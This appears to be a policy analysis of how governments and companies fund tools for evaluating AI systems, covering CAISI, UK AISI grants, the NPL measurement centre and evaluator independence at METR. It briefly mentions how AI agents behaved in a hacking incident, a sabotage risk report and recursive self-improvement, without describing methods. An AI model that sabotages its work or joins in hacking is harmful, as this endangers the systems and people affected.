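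IFP grouped the centre's duties into four areas, estimated the staff each would need, and added support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. The largest item is $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards. IFP expects CAISI to hire many engineers at first and later move them to other work, because a finished test "can run for many years" before it needs a major update. That is optimistic for the test questions, though it may be true of the software. If Esposito and Zhang are right that benchmarks for leading models become obsolete quickly, CAISI would need to keep most of those engineers on test development.

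Hiring technical staff may also be difficult. NIST's plan for 34 new posts lists salaries of about $144,000 for most of the scientists and $169,000 for the more senior ones. IFP assumes an average of about $195,000 for technical staff and thinks team leaders would need more.

Relatively little core funding would reach outside builders. Of the $16.1 million increase that NIST requested for 2027, about $5.1 million would pay for staff and their benefits, $3.0 million for research contracts and only $0.8 million for grants. The grants would cover less than half the cost of one dose test. IFP's formula implies about $7 million for contracts and grants out of its $84 million. A government that wants to support universities and non-profits therefore can't rely on an institute to pass money on to them unless it sets aside a share for that purpose.

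Core funding is more stable than a grant, but it still depends on Congress passing a budget each year. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, and Congress has missed that date three years running. It settled the 2025 budget in March 2025 and the 2026 budget in January 2026. For 2027 it has passed only a stopgap law, which expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Agencies generally can't start new programmes on stopgap money, so CAISI can't count on the $27 million yet. Such delays may partly explain why NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million it received for AI in 2025. It expected to commit $70.0 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation.

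NIST, CAISI's parent agency, may also shrink while the centre's budget grows. The administration asked for $854 million for NIST in 2027, compared with $1,847 million in 2026. Much of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had requested. Excluding those projects, the cut is still about 28%. CAISI borrows measurement experts from the rest of NIST, so it could have fewer people to consult.

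Ministers can also change an institute's priorities without holding a new competition. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Secretary announced its conversion in 2025 in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and IFP describes the revised mandate as more focused on national security and foreign AI. A NIST presentation (2026) lists the adoption of American AI at home and abroad and competition with China among the centre's current concerns. The request for 2027 includes $5 million for research and published evaluations, aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". An institute with these priorities may still build excellent tests for cyberattacks, but it has less reason to build the dose test. A researcher who thinks the dose test matters more would have to look elsewhere for money.

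### Foundations and consortia

A government can also help set up a separate organisation that companies, charities and public bodies run together. The organisation owns the shared tools, its board decides what to build next, and members pay fees or lend staff. If the government paid half the upkeep of the dose test and 100 members split the rest equally, each would owe £2,500 a year. To discourage free riding, the organisation would have to offer members something extra, such as a vote on new questions.

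Congress is considering a related body. The EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and philanthropists could support CAISI and other parts of NIST. IFP sees it as a way to pay for fellowships and partnerships that are hard to run inside a government agency. It would supplement CAISI's public budget, not replace it. Members introduced the bill in one Congress and reintroduced it in the next, and IFP warns that it may not pass. The foundation would have to decide what AI companies could pay for at CAISI, which tests their models.

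The members of the FAR.AI consortium came together to carry out one contract for one customer, and they have no obligation to maintain the tests together after it ends. A foundation, by contrast, has its own staff and rules and can maintain a tool for as long as its members keep paying.

Shared control means no single funder, including the government, decides everything. This is useful when competing companies need to trust the same tool. It can also slow decisions, because a board of developers, regulators and patients' groups may take months to agree on what counts as an unsafe answer.

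### Subsidised test facilities

A test facility is a permanent place, or at least a permanent team, with the equipment and expertise to test other people's systems. A company brings its chatbot, the facility tests it, and public money covers some or all of the cost. The customer chooses the system and often what question the tests should answer, while the facility owns the tests and maintains them between customers.

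This arrangement suits secret tests. If a facility charged £12,500 for the dose test, the price that all 100 users could afford, a £750,000 subsidy would cover the rest of the cost and the questions could stay secret. The subsidy would mostly help the 80 small charities and clinics, since the 20 large companies would have been willing to pay more.

A facility can also work mainly for regulators. Before the EU adopted the AI Act, the European Commission invited bids for a pilot to prepare "Union testing facilities" for AI. These would give independent technical advice to the AI Board, which brings together the EU's member states, and to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with the law. The pilot was intended to show what a full-scale facility would need. Once one existed, an authority that suspected a medical chatbot of giving dangerous advice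 could send it to experts there instead of building its own laboratory.

A start-up may want a quick test and private advice on improving its product, while an authority needs evidence that will stand up if the company challenges its decision, including records of the exact product version and every setting. A facility that serves both has to keep the work separate, or start-ups will worry that asking for help could lead to an investigation.

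Facilities are slow to set up and may go unused. Software tests may not need a building. Facilities are easiest to justify when the equipment is expensive or the data must not leave the premises, as with a robot that lifts patients or a model that reads hospital scans.

### Computing power, data and staff

Some builders need things that money can't easily buy. A government can give them time on a public supercomputer, let them use official data, or persuade a developer to give them access to a model. The builder normally chooses the research question and keeps the result. The help lasts for a set period or a set amount of computing, and after that the builder has to find another way to maintain the tool.

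The US has run the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot since 2024. A federal task force had recommended that it offer researchers computing power, data, software and testing tools through a single website. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress provided $30 million for the pilot in 2026, which is three times the maximum for CAISI. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make NAIRR permanent. Obernolte, who sponsored that bill as well, told colleagues that advanced research might otherwise happen only inside large companies. NAIRR supports all kinds of AI research, so the $30 million does not measure support for people who build assessment tools.

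Computing power is a large part of the cost of some tests and almost none of the cost of others. IFP points out that an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do must try it with different supporting software and then read hundreds of pages of its output, which takes both computers and people. For the dose test, the expensive part is paying the pharmacists, which free computing power wouldn't cover.

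Data may be more valuable. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* gives the example of a test for unlawful discrimination, which can require information that many organisations don't have. A health service could similarly give the builders of the dose test real questions from patients, with the names removed, so that they could check that their test questions resemble what people ask. The health service would have to protect the patients' privacy, which might take longer than writing the test questions.

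Governments can also lend staff. IFP suggests that CAISI borrow employees from other agencies and from outside government, or sell evaluations to agencies that need them. It describes these measures as stopgaps that wouldn't sustain even its "limited" version of the centre. Someone on a one-year loan can build a test but will probably have left by the time it needs an update.

Access to unreleased models is the hardest kind of help to replace, and a government can't always provide it. AISI, for example, went 17 days without access. A small non-profit has even less influence, so a grant for testing leading models may be of little use unless the funder has arranged access beforehand.

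### The American plan of 2024

NTIA's *Recommendations* (March 2024) advised the US government to combine most of these methods. It called for federal spending on evaluators, datasets, computing power, tools for access to AI systems, and research on better tests. It also urged Congress to fund the new AI Safety Institute and establish NAIRR permanently. NTIA noted that most evaluation talent was inside private laboratories and that too few auditors were both competent and independent.

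NTIA also wanted the government to create demand for assessments. It recommended that agencies require independent evaluations of some high-risk AI and that government suppliers adopt sound assurance practices. It acknowledged that there weren't yet enough auditors to examine every high-risk system, but said a legal requirement would encourage more people to enter the profession. Requiring audits could cost taxpayers less than grants, since companies would pay for their own. But it would do less to produce shared tests, because auditors could still leave those for others to build.

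Congress did not follow with a large programme. NIST had asked that same month for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing (Public Knowledge, 2025). A year later, Congress extended the previous year's funding arrangements to September 2025 instead of agreeing a new budget. The new administration kept the institute but changed its name and priorities, and NAIRR is still a pilot. NTIA also proposed national registers of high-risk AI systems and of audits, and a database of incidents. The closest equivalent to these in the bills the House committee approved in June 2026 is a voluntary NIST programme to track flaws in AI systems.

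NTIA can't be credited with everything that did happen. The AI Safety Institute already existed and the NAIRR pilot had begun when the agency made its recommendations. The later arguments for a bigger CAISI mostly concern cyberattacks and competition with China, which were not NTIA's main reasons for supporting auditors.

In a footnote, NTIA mentioned that fees from AI companies could pay for the government's work, as fees do for some federal inspections, but it took no position on the idea. Fees may become more relevant if budgets stay tight. They could protect an institute from late budgets, though its income would then depend on the companies it tests.

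### What the money achieves

Governments publish much more about what they spend on these tools than about what the tools achieve. NIST's budget request for 2027 measures the expansion of CAISI only by the number of reports the centre publishes on tests of leading models. With the extra money, CAISI would publish 8 reports in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029, instead of 4 rising to 5. That is 31 additional reports over five years. If the increase of about $16 million continued every year, each additional report would cost about $2.6 million, although the money would also pay for other work.

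Reports are easy to count, but CAISI could meet its target with 12 that nobody uses. It would be more useful to know how often a developer fixed a problem because of a test, whether an agency changed a decision, and whether models that scored well later caused less harm. The fixes that Brundage and colleagues report after tests by CAISI and AISI are encouraging, but they don't show whether a contractor with the same budget and access would have found the same problems.

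It is too early to expect results from the Commission's tender, and they will be harder to judge later because the tools are secret. NAIRR could count its users and the computing time they received, but it couldn't tell from those figures whether a project produced a test that anyone still runs. Nobody appears to have compared the funding methods directly, for instance by checking how many tools from grants, contracts and institutes were still in use three years after first release. Funders could do this cheaply with records they already have.

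The ratings in the following table are therefore judgements from how each method works and from the examples above, not measurements of success.

| Method | Speed | Openness to small non-profits | Continuity | Government influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Moderate, because reviewers must rank proposals | High, if the application is short | Low, since money stops on a fixed date | Moderate: the agency picks the subject and applicants pick the question |
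| Contract | Moderate; over six months in the EU tender | Moderate, and better within a consortium | Low, unless the contract includes updates | High: officials write the specification |
| Core funding | Slow to set up, quick afterwards | Low, unless the institute sets money aside for outsiders | High, but subject to yearly budgets | High: ministers can change the priorities |
| Foundation or consortium | Slow, because members must agree | Depends on fees and voting rules | High for a foundation while members pay; low for a consortium with one contract | Low to moderate, as other members share control |
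| Test facility | Slow to build, quick to use | High for users, lower for those who want to build tools | High while the subsidy lasts | Moderate, and higher if regulators are the main customers |
| Help in kind | Quick if the computers or data already exist | High for groups with the staff to use it | Low, since each allocation runs out | Low over the question, high over who gets access |

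## Two British routes: open grants and one award to a national laboratory

Britain has recently paid for similar work in two different ways. AISI held open competitions and divided the money among many small projects. Its parent department, DSIT, announced an £11 million fund for new assurance tools, then gave one laboratory a contract for nearly that amount without a competition. The sums are close enough to compare, although much of the research AISI funded had little to do with assessment tools.

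### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI's first grant scheme paid for research on protecting hospitals, financial markets, transport and similar systems from the risks of using AI in them. The minister Michelle Donelan promised up to £8.5 million for it at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*.

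Universities, businesses and non-profits in Britain and abroad submitted more than 300 applications. *Strengthening AI resilience*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the selection. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and an expert panel judged those on merit and potential impact. AISI then chose 20, about 1 in 15 of the original applications.

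Each winner received up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million, less than half of what Donelan had promised. AISI called the awards "seed grants", so it may have meant to keep some money for a second stage.

The competition was open to almost anyone, including small non-profit evaluators, but a university is the first-named organisation on 17 of the 20 projects. The first-named organisations on the other three are the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI and data science), the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, and a company called Newtons Tree. No small non-profit evaluator leads a project.

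Only three of the 20 titles mention evaluating or assessing AI systems. A team at Oxford proposed evaluations and certification for AI agents that work inside a computer's operating system. A team at King's College London set out to evaluate how groups of AI agents cooperate. A third team, from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology, is assessing the privacy risk from models that can work out where a photograph was taken. Newtons Tree's project, on the oversight of language models in clinics, is the closest to the medicine-dose test. Most of the remaining projects are on other subjects, such as disinformation after a security incident or how to investigate AI accidents.

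AISI expected results within 12 months, and the projects were under way by June 2025, so they should have finished by now. But AISI doesn't appear to have published a list of what they produced. Some of the teams may well have released useful tests, but outsiders can't easily tell how many, or whether anyone uses them.

In 2024 DSIT ran a smaller competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI systems for bias in healthcare, recruitment, financial services and higher education. The challenge ended in March 2025. Its results are easier to trace than those of a scheme about society's resilience in general, probably because DSIT had asked for one kind of tool. The UK government reports that all the solutions are now publicly available, but it has not reported how many organisations have adopted them.

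### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened its second scheme, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives its size as £5 million. Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund can support 25 to 100 projects.

*AISI Challenge Fund*, the AI Security Institute's official listing, invites applications from researchers at universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. Companies could enter the earlier competition but are not listed as eligible for this one. Applicants must propose research that would not happen without the grant. This requirement is a sensible guard against displacing private money, though AISI mostly has to take applicants' word for it.

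Selection has two stages. A team first sends a short expression of interest, and AISI decides within about four weeks whether to shortlist it. A research sponsor from AISI's staff then spends around two weeks helping the team improve the full proposal. The decision follows within another four weeks, so the whole process should take about ten weeks. Bidders for the European Commission's tender waited more than five months.

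The Challenge Fund is unusual in offering a research sponsor, whose help is valuable to a small charity that has never written a proposal. AISI has people who can give this help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has recruited top technical staff although it pays less than the private sector. But a team that rewrites its plan with the funder's adviser will probably move closer to what the funder already wanted. The fund therefore gives AISI more control over the research question than an ordinary grant, and may bring in fewer ideas that AISI's own staff find odd.

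Small organisations also have to cover their costs until the grant money arrives. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. This is better than paying at the end of the project, as AISI points out, but a charity that spends £200,000 over a year still has to find about £17,000 for the first month, and more if the paperwork is slow. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* allows one payment in advance, but only in exceptional cases.

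Other British competitions have had different entry rules. Innovate UK offered up to £4.5 million for benchmarks and datasets that would help the AI industry grow. UKRI's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* required a British business or a research and technology organisation to lead each project, and at least one of the partners claiming money had to be a small or medium-sized company. A university could join a team but not lead it, so the group that wrote the dose test would have needed to find a company before it could apply.

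AISI has since helped to run the Alignment Project, an open competition with government, industry and charitable funders. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with up to £1 million for each. The money is for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and only some of that research involves measurement, but the project shows that AISI can handle open competitions much larger than the Challenge Fund.

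### An £11 million fund and a £10.5 million contract

The second route also began as a plan for open applications. On 3 September 2025 the government announced the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, worth £11 million, for new tools and methods to deal with the risks of highly capable AI. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* said applications were "due to open in the Spring". The government's roadmap, published the same day, gave two reasons for the fund: outside assurance firms often know too little about how developers build AI, and Britain had few places where the two could do research together. AISI could not fill the gap alone because it concentrates on security risks from advanced AI.

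On 7 January 2026, in the notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), DSIT said it would make a direct award (a public contract without competition) to NPL, Britain's main measurement laboratory. DSIT relied on Schedule 5 of the procurement rules, which allows a direct award when there is no competition "for technical reasons" and no reasonable alternative to the supplier. DSIT did not state in the notice what the technical reasons were or which alternatives it had considered.

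The contract gives the new Centre for AI Measurement four tasks:

- to set up a centre of excellence that helps people to create new testing and evaluation tools more quickly
- to research good practice and performance measures for AI systems, especially highly capable ones
- to help companies develop and check new assurance products and services
- to coordinate the sharing of knowledge among assurance firms, measurement scientists and international partners

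DSIT published its award decision 31 minutes after the first notice. A standstill period of eight working days followed, in which other organisations could object before DSIT signed. The two sides signed the contract on 21 January. It runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030 and is worth £10.5 million before VAT, or about £2.6 million a year. That yearly amount is less than a twentieth of AISI's annual budget and would pay for one £2 million dose test each year, leaving about £600,000 for other work.

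### From the contract to the launch

In September 2026, during its first year, the Centre opened a call for evidence on AI testing, which closed on 9 October. The computer scientist Tom Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that the answers will help decide which testing problems the Centre takes on first. NPL asked assurance firms, developers, regulators, researchers and organisations that buy AI what they can't currently test, what stops them, and where public support would help. The form's list of sectors had no category for media, culture or sport, so Crick encouraged people in those fields to respond under "Other".

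A consultation of this kind provides some of the information that a competition would have. An open call for proposals would have shown DSIT which problems 300 applicants thought worth solving. A questionnaire can identify the same problems with far less work for everybody, but it is worse at collecting solutions, because a small company with a clever method has little reason to describe it to a laboratory that already has the money.

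The Centre officially launched at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Teddington on 10 November, seven months into the contract. The programme in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* included talks by its scientists on measurement protocols (step-by-step instructions for running a test). A deputy director of AISI spoke on one panel, and people from industry and policy organisations discussed shared priorities on another.

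### Money for outside applicants

No application round for the £11 million fund appears to have opened in spring 2026 or since. Official accounts differ on how the Centre and the fund are related, so it is unclear what happened to the money.

NPL announced on 29 January that the Centre was "a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund" and would deliver the fund's objectives. On the same day, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) listed the fund and the Centre as separate items and repeated word for word the September roadmap's promise that the first round would open in the spring. An official may have copied the promise from the roadmap. In February a member of the House of Lords asked how the government was supporting innovation in AI assurance. The minister's reply in March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), mentioned the Centre but not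 a round of applications.

In July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, still described the £11 million as money the fund "will issue" and listed no awards. This is weak evidence that a round is coming, because the same entry gives the fund's starting year as 2023, two years before the government announced it.

The most likely explanation is that the contract used up nearly all of the fund. NPL's description and the closeness of the two sums both suggest this. If so, £0.5 million, about 5% of the fund, was left over. That could pay for two grants of £200,000 or ten of £50,000, but DSIT may equally have spent it on running the contract.

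With VAT included, the contract costs £12.6 million, £1.6 million more than the whole fund. So either the £11 million never included VAT or DSIT found extra money. The difference matters less to taxpayers than to the department, because VAT goes back to the government. DSIT does not appear to have explained how it treated the tax or the £0.5 million left over if VAT is excluded.

Outsiders may still receive funding or support. NPL promised that guests at the launch would learn about "future funding and support opportunities", but did not say how much money would be available, when, or whether it would come from the contract. The four tasks include support for industry but not grants. Keir Starmer's government, which announced the fund, has since left office, and its successor can drop an unopened grant round much more easily than cancel a signed contract.

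### The case for one laboratory

The National Physical Laboratory's best claim to the contract is its expertise. Each country has only one national metrology institute, as the laboratory points out, and these institutes have long experience of working out how uncertain a measurement is. AI testing badly needs that experience. If two hospitals run the dose test on the same chatbot and get unsafe-answer rates of 2% and 4%, they need to know whether chance could explain the difference or whether one of them set it up differently. A university team on a one-year grant is unlikely to write a protocol that settles such questions for the whole country.

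NPL's expertise has limits here because there is no reference for "unsafe advice" as there is for a kilogram weight. Pharmacists have to agree on what counts as unsafe before a metrologist can estimate the error. Better measurement could help every hospital get the same score, but that score might still be a poor guide to patients' safety.

British medicine has a precedent for central expertise. The Royal Statistical Society (2024) says that in the early 1990s funders were paying for many health trials, but Britain had no centre of expertise in weighing the evidence on costs and benefits. The National Health Service set up its Health Technology Assessment programme in 1993 to fill the gap, and the society considers it a massive success. The society represents statisticians, who would gain from a similar body for AI, but the history is a reasonable argument for one.

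It is a weaker argument for this contract. The society wanted AISI to create the unit, with statisticians and data scientists on its own staff. That suggests at least one alternative to NPL for part of the work, though perhaps not for all four tasks. The health programme also combines a central body with competitive funding, paying outside researchers to carry out many of its studies, so it doesn't show that a government has to choose between the two.

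NPL's award also has the simpler advantage of continuity. Four years of funding lets NPL hire and train people and correct a protocol after users find mistakes in it, whereas the systemic grants lasted about a year. A single award also saves the effort that goes into failed bids. If each of the 300 applications for those grants took ten days of work at £400 a day, the 280 unsuccessful ones would have cost £1.12 million, more than a quarter of the maximum AISI could have paid the winners. The Challenge Fund's short first stage should reduce this waste.

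It is less certain that one laboratory can coordinate everyone else. The contract covers sharing knowledge but gives the Centre no say over what AISI, Innovate UK or a university builds. AISI also has far more money than the Centre. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes NPL and AISI as jointly anchoring the government's work on innovation and measurement, alongside a separate consortium for the assurance profession. NPL will also develop its own methods, which could bias its judgment of other people's.

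### The case for many grants

Small grants spread the risk of a bad choice. If each of 20 projects had a 10% chance of producing a widely used tool, and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. NPL could run 20 projects too, but the same managers would choose them all, and if they misjudged what hospitals need, most of the projects could fail together.

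Competitions can also find people whom officials have never heard of. A patients' charity might know that customers describe their tablets by colour and not by name, and build a dose test around that. It could apply to the Challenge Fund, but it could not have bid for the Centre's contract and would now have to persuade NPL to work with it. Even so, the systemic grants were open too and went mostly to universities, so a funder that wants small non-profits to win probably has to reserve some money for them or pay them in advance.

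The main weakness of these grants is that they are small. At £1,200 per difficult question, including the experts' premium, £200,000 buys about 166 questions and nothing else. That could pay for a trial version of the dose test, but not for the full test or its upkeep. AISI could use small grants to try out many ideas, as long as somebody else then pays to develop the best ones.

NPL could fill that role or run the competition itself. If it set aside one year's money, it could award 13 grants of £200,000 and still have three-quarters of the contract for its own scientists, who could then check the winning tools and keep them up to date. This seems better than either route alone, and it would keep the government's original promise of open applications. It is unclear whether the contract allows this.

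### Results that would show which worked better

The Centre could meet all of its published performance targets without releasing a tool that anyone uses. According to DSIT, it must produce at least three research outputs a year and hold at least three events. It also needs at least three joint projects or industry events in total, and a similar number of training or outreach sessions for schools, small businesses or local communities.

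The two routes can be compared fairly because they received similar sums. The systemic grants and the Challenge Fund come to £9 million at most, against £10.5 million for the Centre. Three years after each tool's release, the government could count how many organisations other than the builder had used it in the past year, and ask for examples of decisions the tool had changed. It would have to exclude grants that never aimed to produce a tool, or the competitions would look worse than they were.

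The Centre would clearly look like the better investment if several laboratories followed an NPL protocol and their scores agreed within the stated margin of error, because scattered grants rarely produce such agreement. The competitions would look better if hospitals and regulators mostly relied on tools that neither NPL nor AISI had thought of.

AISI could also use its records to check whether the grants made a difference. The reviewers shortlisted 82 applications for the systemic grants, and 62 of them received nothing. If many of those teams went ahead anyway, the winners might have done so too, and the public money bought less than it seemed to. If nearly all of them gave up, the grants probably mattered. DSIT can't make the same check on the Centre, because a direct award has no unsuccessful applicants to compare.

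## Who pays the evaluator, and whether the evaluator stays independent

A grant from AISI or a contract from DSIT frees an evaluator from having to sell its results to the companies it tests, but doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot gives unsafe advice in 3% of its answers, but its maker advertises a rate below 1%. An independent evaluator could find the true rate and publish it even if the maker objected. That independence depends on who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, who controls its access to the chatbot, and who decides what it may publish.

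A maker with any one of these powers can get a better result than its chatbot deserves. If it pays the evaluator, it can hint that it won't hire them again after a harsh report. If it chooses the evaluator, it can pick one known for leniency and won't need to apply pressure. If it controls access, it can supply a version with more safeguards than customers get. If it controls publication, it can delete the 3% figure after the evaluator finds it.

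The financial pressure can be large even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose an audit firm makes $100,000 a year in profit from a client that would keep it for five more years after a favourable report but drop it after a critical one. Publishing the critical report would cost the firm $500,000. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper adds that research on financial auditing has found that auditors are systematically biased towards the conclusions managers want. AI evaluators may be easier to sway than accountants because they have fewer standards to follow and more freedom to choose what they test.

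### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, publishes the terms on which it works with AI companies, so outsiders can judge its independence in some detail. From August to October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer matters to regulators because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

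METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it did use free tokens, the units in which companies charge for the use of their models. Free tokens can be worth a lot compared with an evaluator's other costs. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, which would cost roughly $100,000 at the average salary of $195,000 that IFP assumes for CAISI's technical staff. METR used $400,000 in tokens for another investigation, and OpenAI paid for them, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That investigation examined how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face, so OpenAI covered a large part of the cost of an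 inquiry into an incident in which it was involved.

Free tokens threaten an evaluator's independence mainly when a company can cut them off after a critical report. METR's website lists five companies that have given it access and tokens (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), so it depends less on any one of them. It uses the access and tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free access can also be a legal expectation instead of a favour. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" to let external evaluators test those models without charge.

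Anthropic also chose its evaluator. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Having several evaluators makes it harder to suppress a finding, but it also lets the company give more work to whichever one causes the least trouble. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would also exclude evaluators that have other significant business with that company.

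METR saw far more than most evaluators do, including data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of internal models, and it interviewed about 15 employees. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. An evaluator in this position has to rely partly on the company's own figures. On 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

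Anthropic had the most control over publication. It could redact any non-public information from METR's text, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

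Readers can examine the part of the argument based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures how capable models are. By this measure, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when METR includes other developers' models. Only METR and Anthropic have been able to examine the redacted evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

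The redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets this but accepts redactions if they were necessary to get the assessment at all. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He suggests that Congress ask for the full version.

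The differences between two versions of another document support giving an outsider access. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was only just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The two versions are consistent, since Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But anyone who read only the public version would have thought AI was further from doubling the pace of research than Anthropic's own figures suggested.

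METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a survey about how people used its models provided little evidence about overall risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These criticisms are good evidence that free tokens have not made METR reluctant to criticise the company, though we can't tell from them whether its agreements kept anything else out of print.

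METR's terms have improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw partway through for any reason, including disliking the direction of the work. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In November, by contrast, readers at least learned that important evidence was missing.

Companies can have legitimate reasons to redact safety information. Anthropic argues that some of its information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could at least read what the public would not see. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR researcher Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards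 while relying on "opaque judgment".

A neutral reviewer could partly address both concerns. If Anthropic wanted to delete a paragraph and METR objected, a regulator or a retired judge could read it in private and decide whether the deletion was necessary. This would protect the company's secrets without letting it make the final decision about what counts as a secret.

### Industry money for people who build tests

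Companies also pay outsiders to build tools. They can give up control over publication much more easily in this case, because a benchmark need not contain any of their secrets. In 2026 Anthropic offered $5 million for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, including evaluations of how chatbots respond to people in distress. *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026) describes the terms. Grants are typically between $500,000 and $1.5 million, so three to ten teams could receive one. The teams must make every evaluation open source and disclose who funded it. Anthropic promises not to veto or delay their findings.

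These publication terms are better than the ones METR accepted. If a team finds that Anthropic's chatbot gives a suicidal user in Kenya an American helpline number, the team can publish the result, and anyone can rerun the test. Access is also less of a problem because the team can test the chatbot that the public uses. Anthropic does, however, supply research access and occasional technical advice.

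But Anthropic still chooses the winners. Suppose it receives five good proposals on whether chatbots make lonely people dependent on them, and five good ones on helpline numbers. If it funds only the helpline projects, every published result may be honest, but the public will learn nothing about dependence. The example topics are somewhat reassuring because they include harmful emotional dependence and whether a chatbot puts longer conversations ahead of the user's interests. A company that wanted only comfortable questions would probably have left those out. Anthropic could remove more of the doubt by letting an outside panel choose the winners.

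Even the smallest typical grant is larger than the £200,000 maximum in AISI's two grant schemes. A developer may be the only funder offering enough money for a team that needs to pay psychiatrists in several countries. Governments that want to give builders an alternative will need to offer larger grants.

The AI Safety Fund shows that control over what gets funded can change while the donors stay the same. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists set it up in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the money at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over management of the fund.

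According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals have shared more than $5 million, an average of about half a million dollars each. The Forum mentions a "rigorous review process" but does not say who made the final decisions. The grants do not look like an attempt to fund flattering research. They include an evaluation of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and a study of how people perform cybersecurity work with and without AI.

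The fund's list of grantees shows how small the field is. Three of them, SecureBio, FAR.AI and Nemesys Insights, also belong to the consortium that builds tests for the European Commission, which supervises the fund's donors. SecureBio has also won a contract from CAISI and works with Anthropic as an evaluator. Barring evaluators who have ever taken developers' money would exclude some of the most experienced people in the field. It would be more practical to require disclosure and a waiting period during which an evaluator can't assess a company that recently funded it.

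### Public money and the British access dispute

Taxpayers fund AISI, so no developer can threaten its budget, but in September 2026 it still lost early access to new American models. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold them back from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. A senior American official said that the White House wanted to ensure US systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, and that the companies were American.

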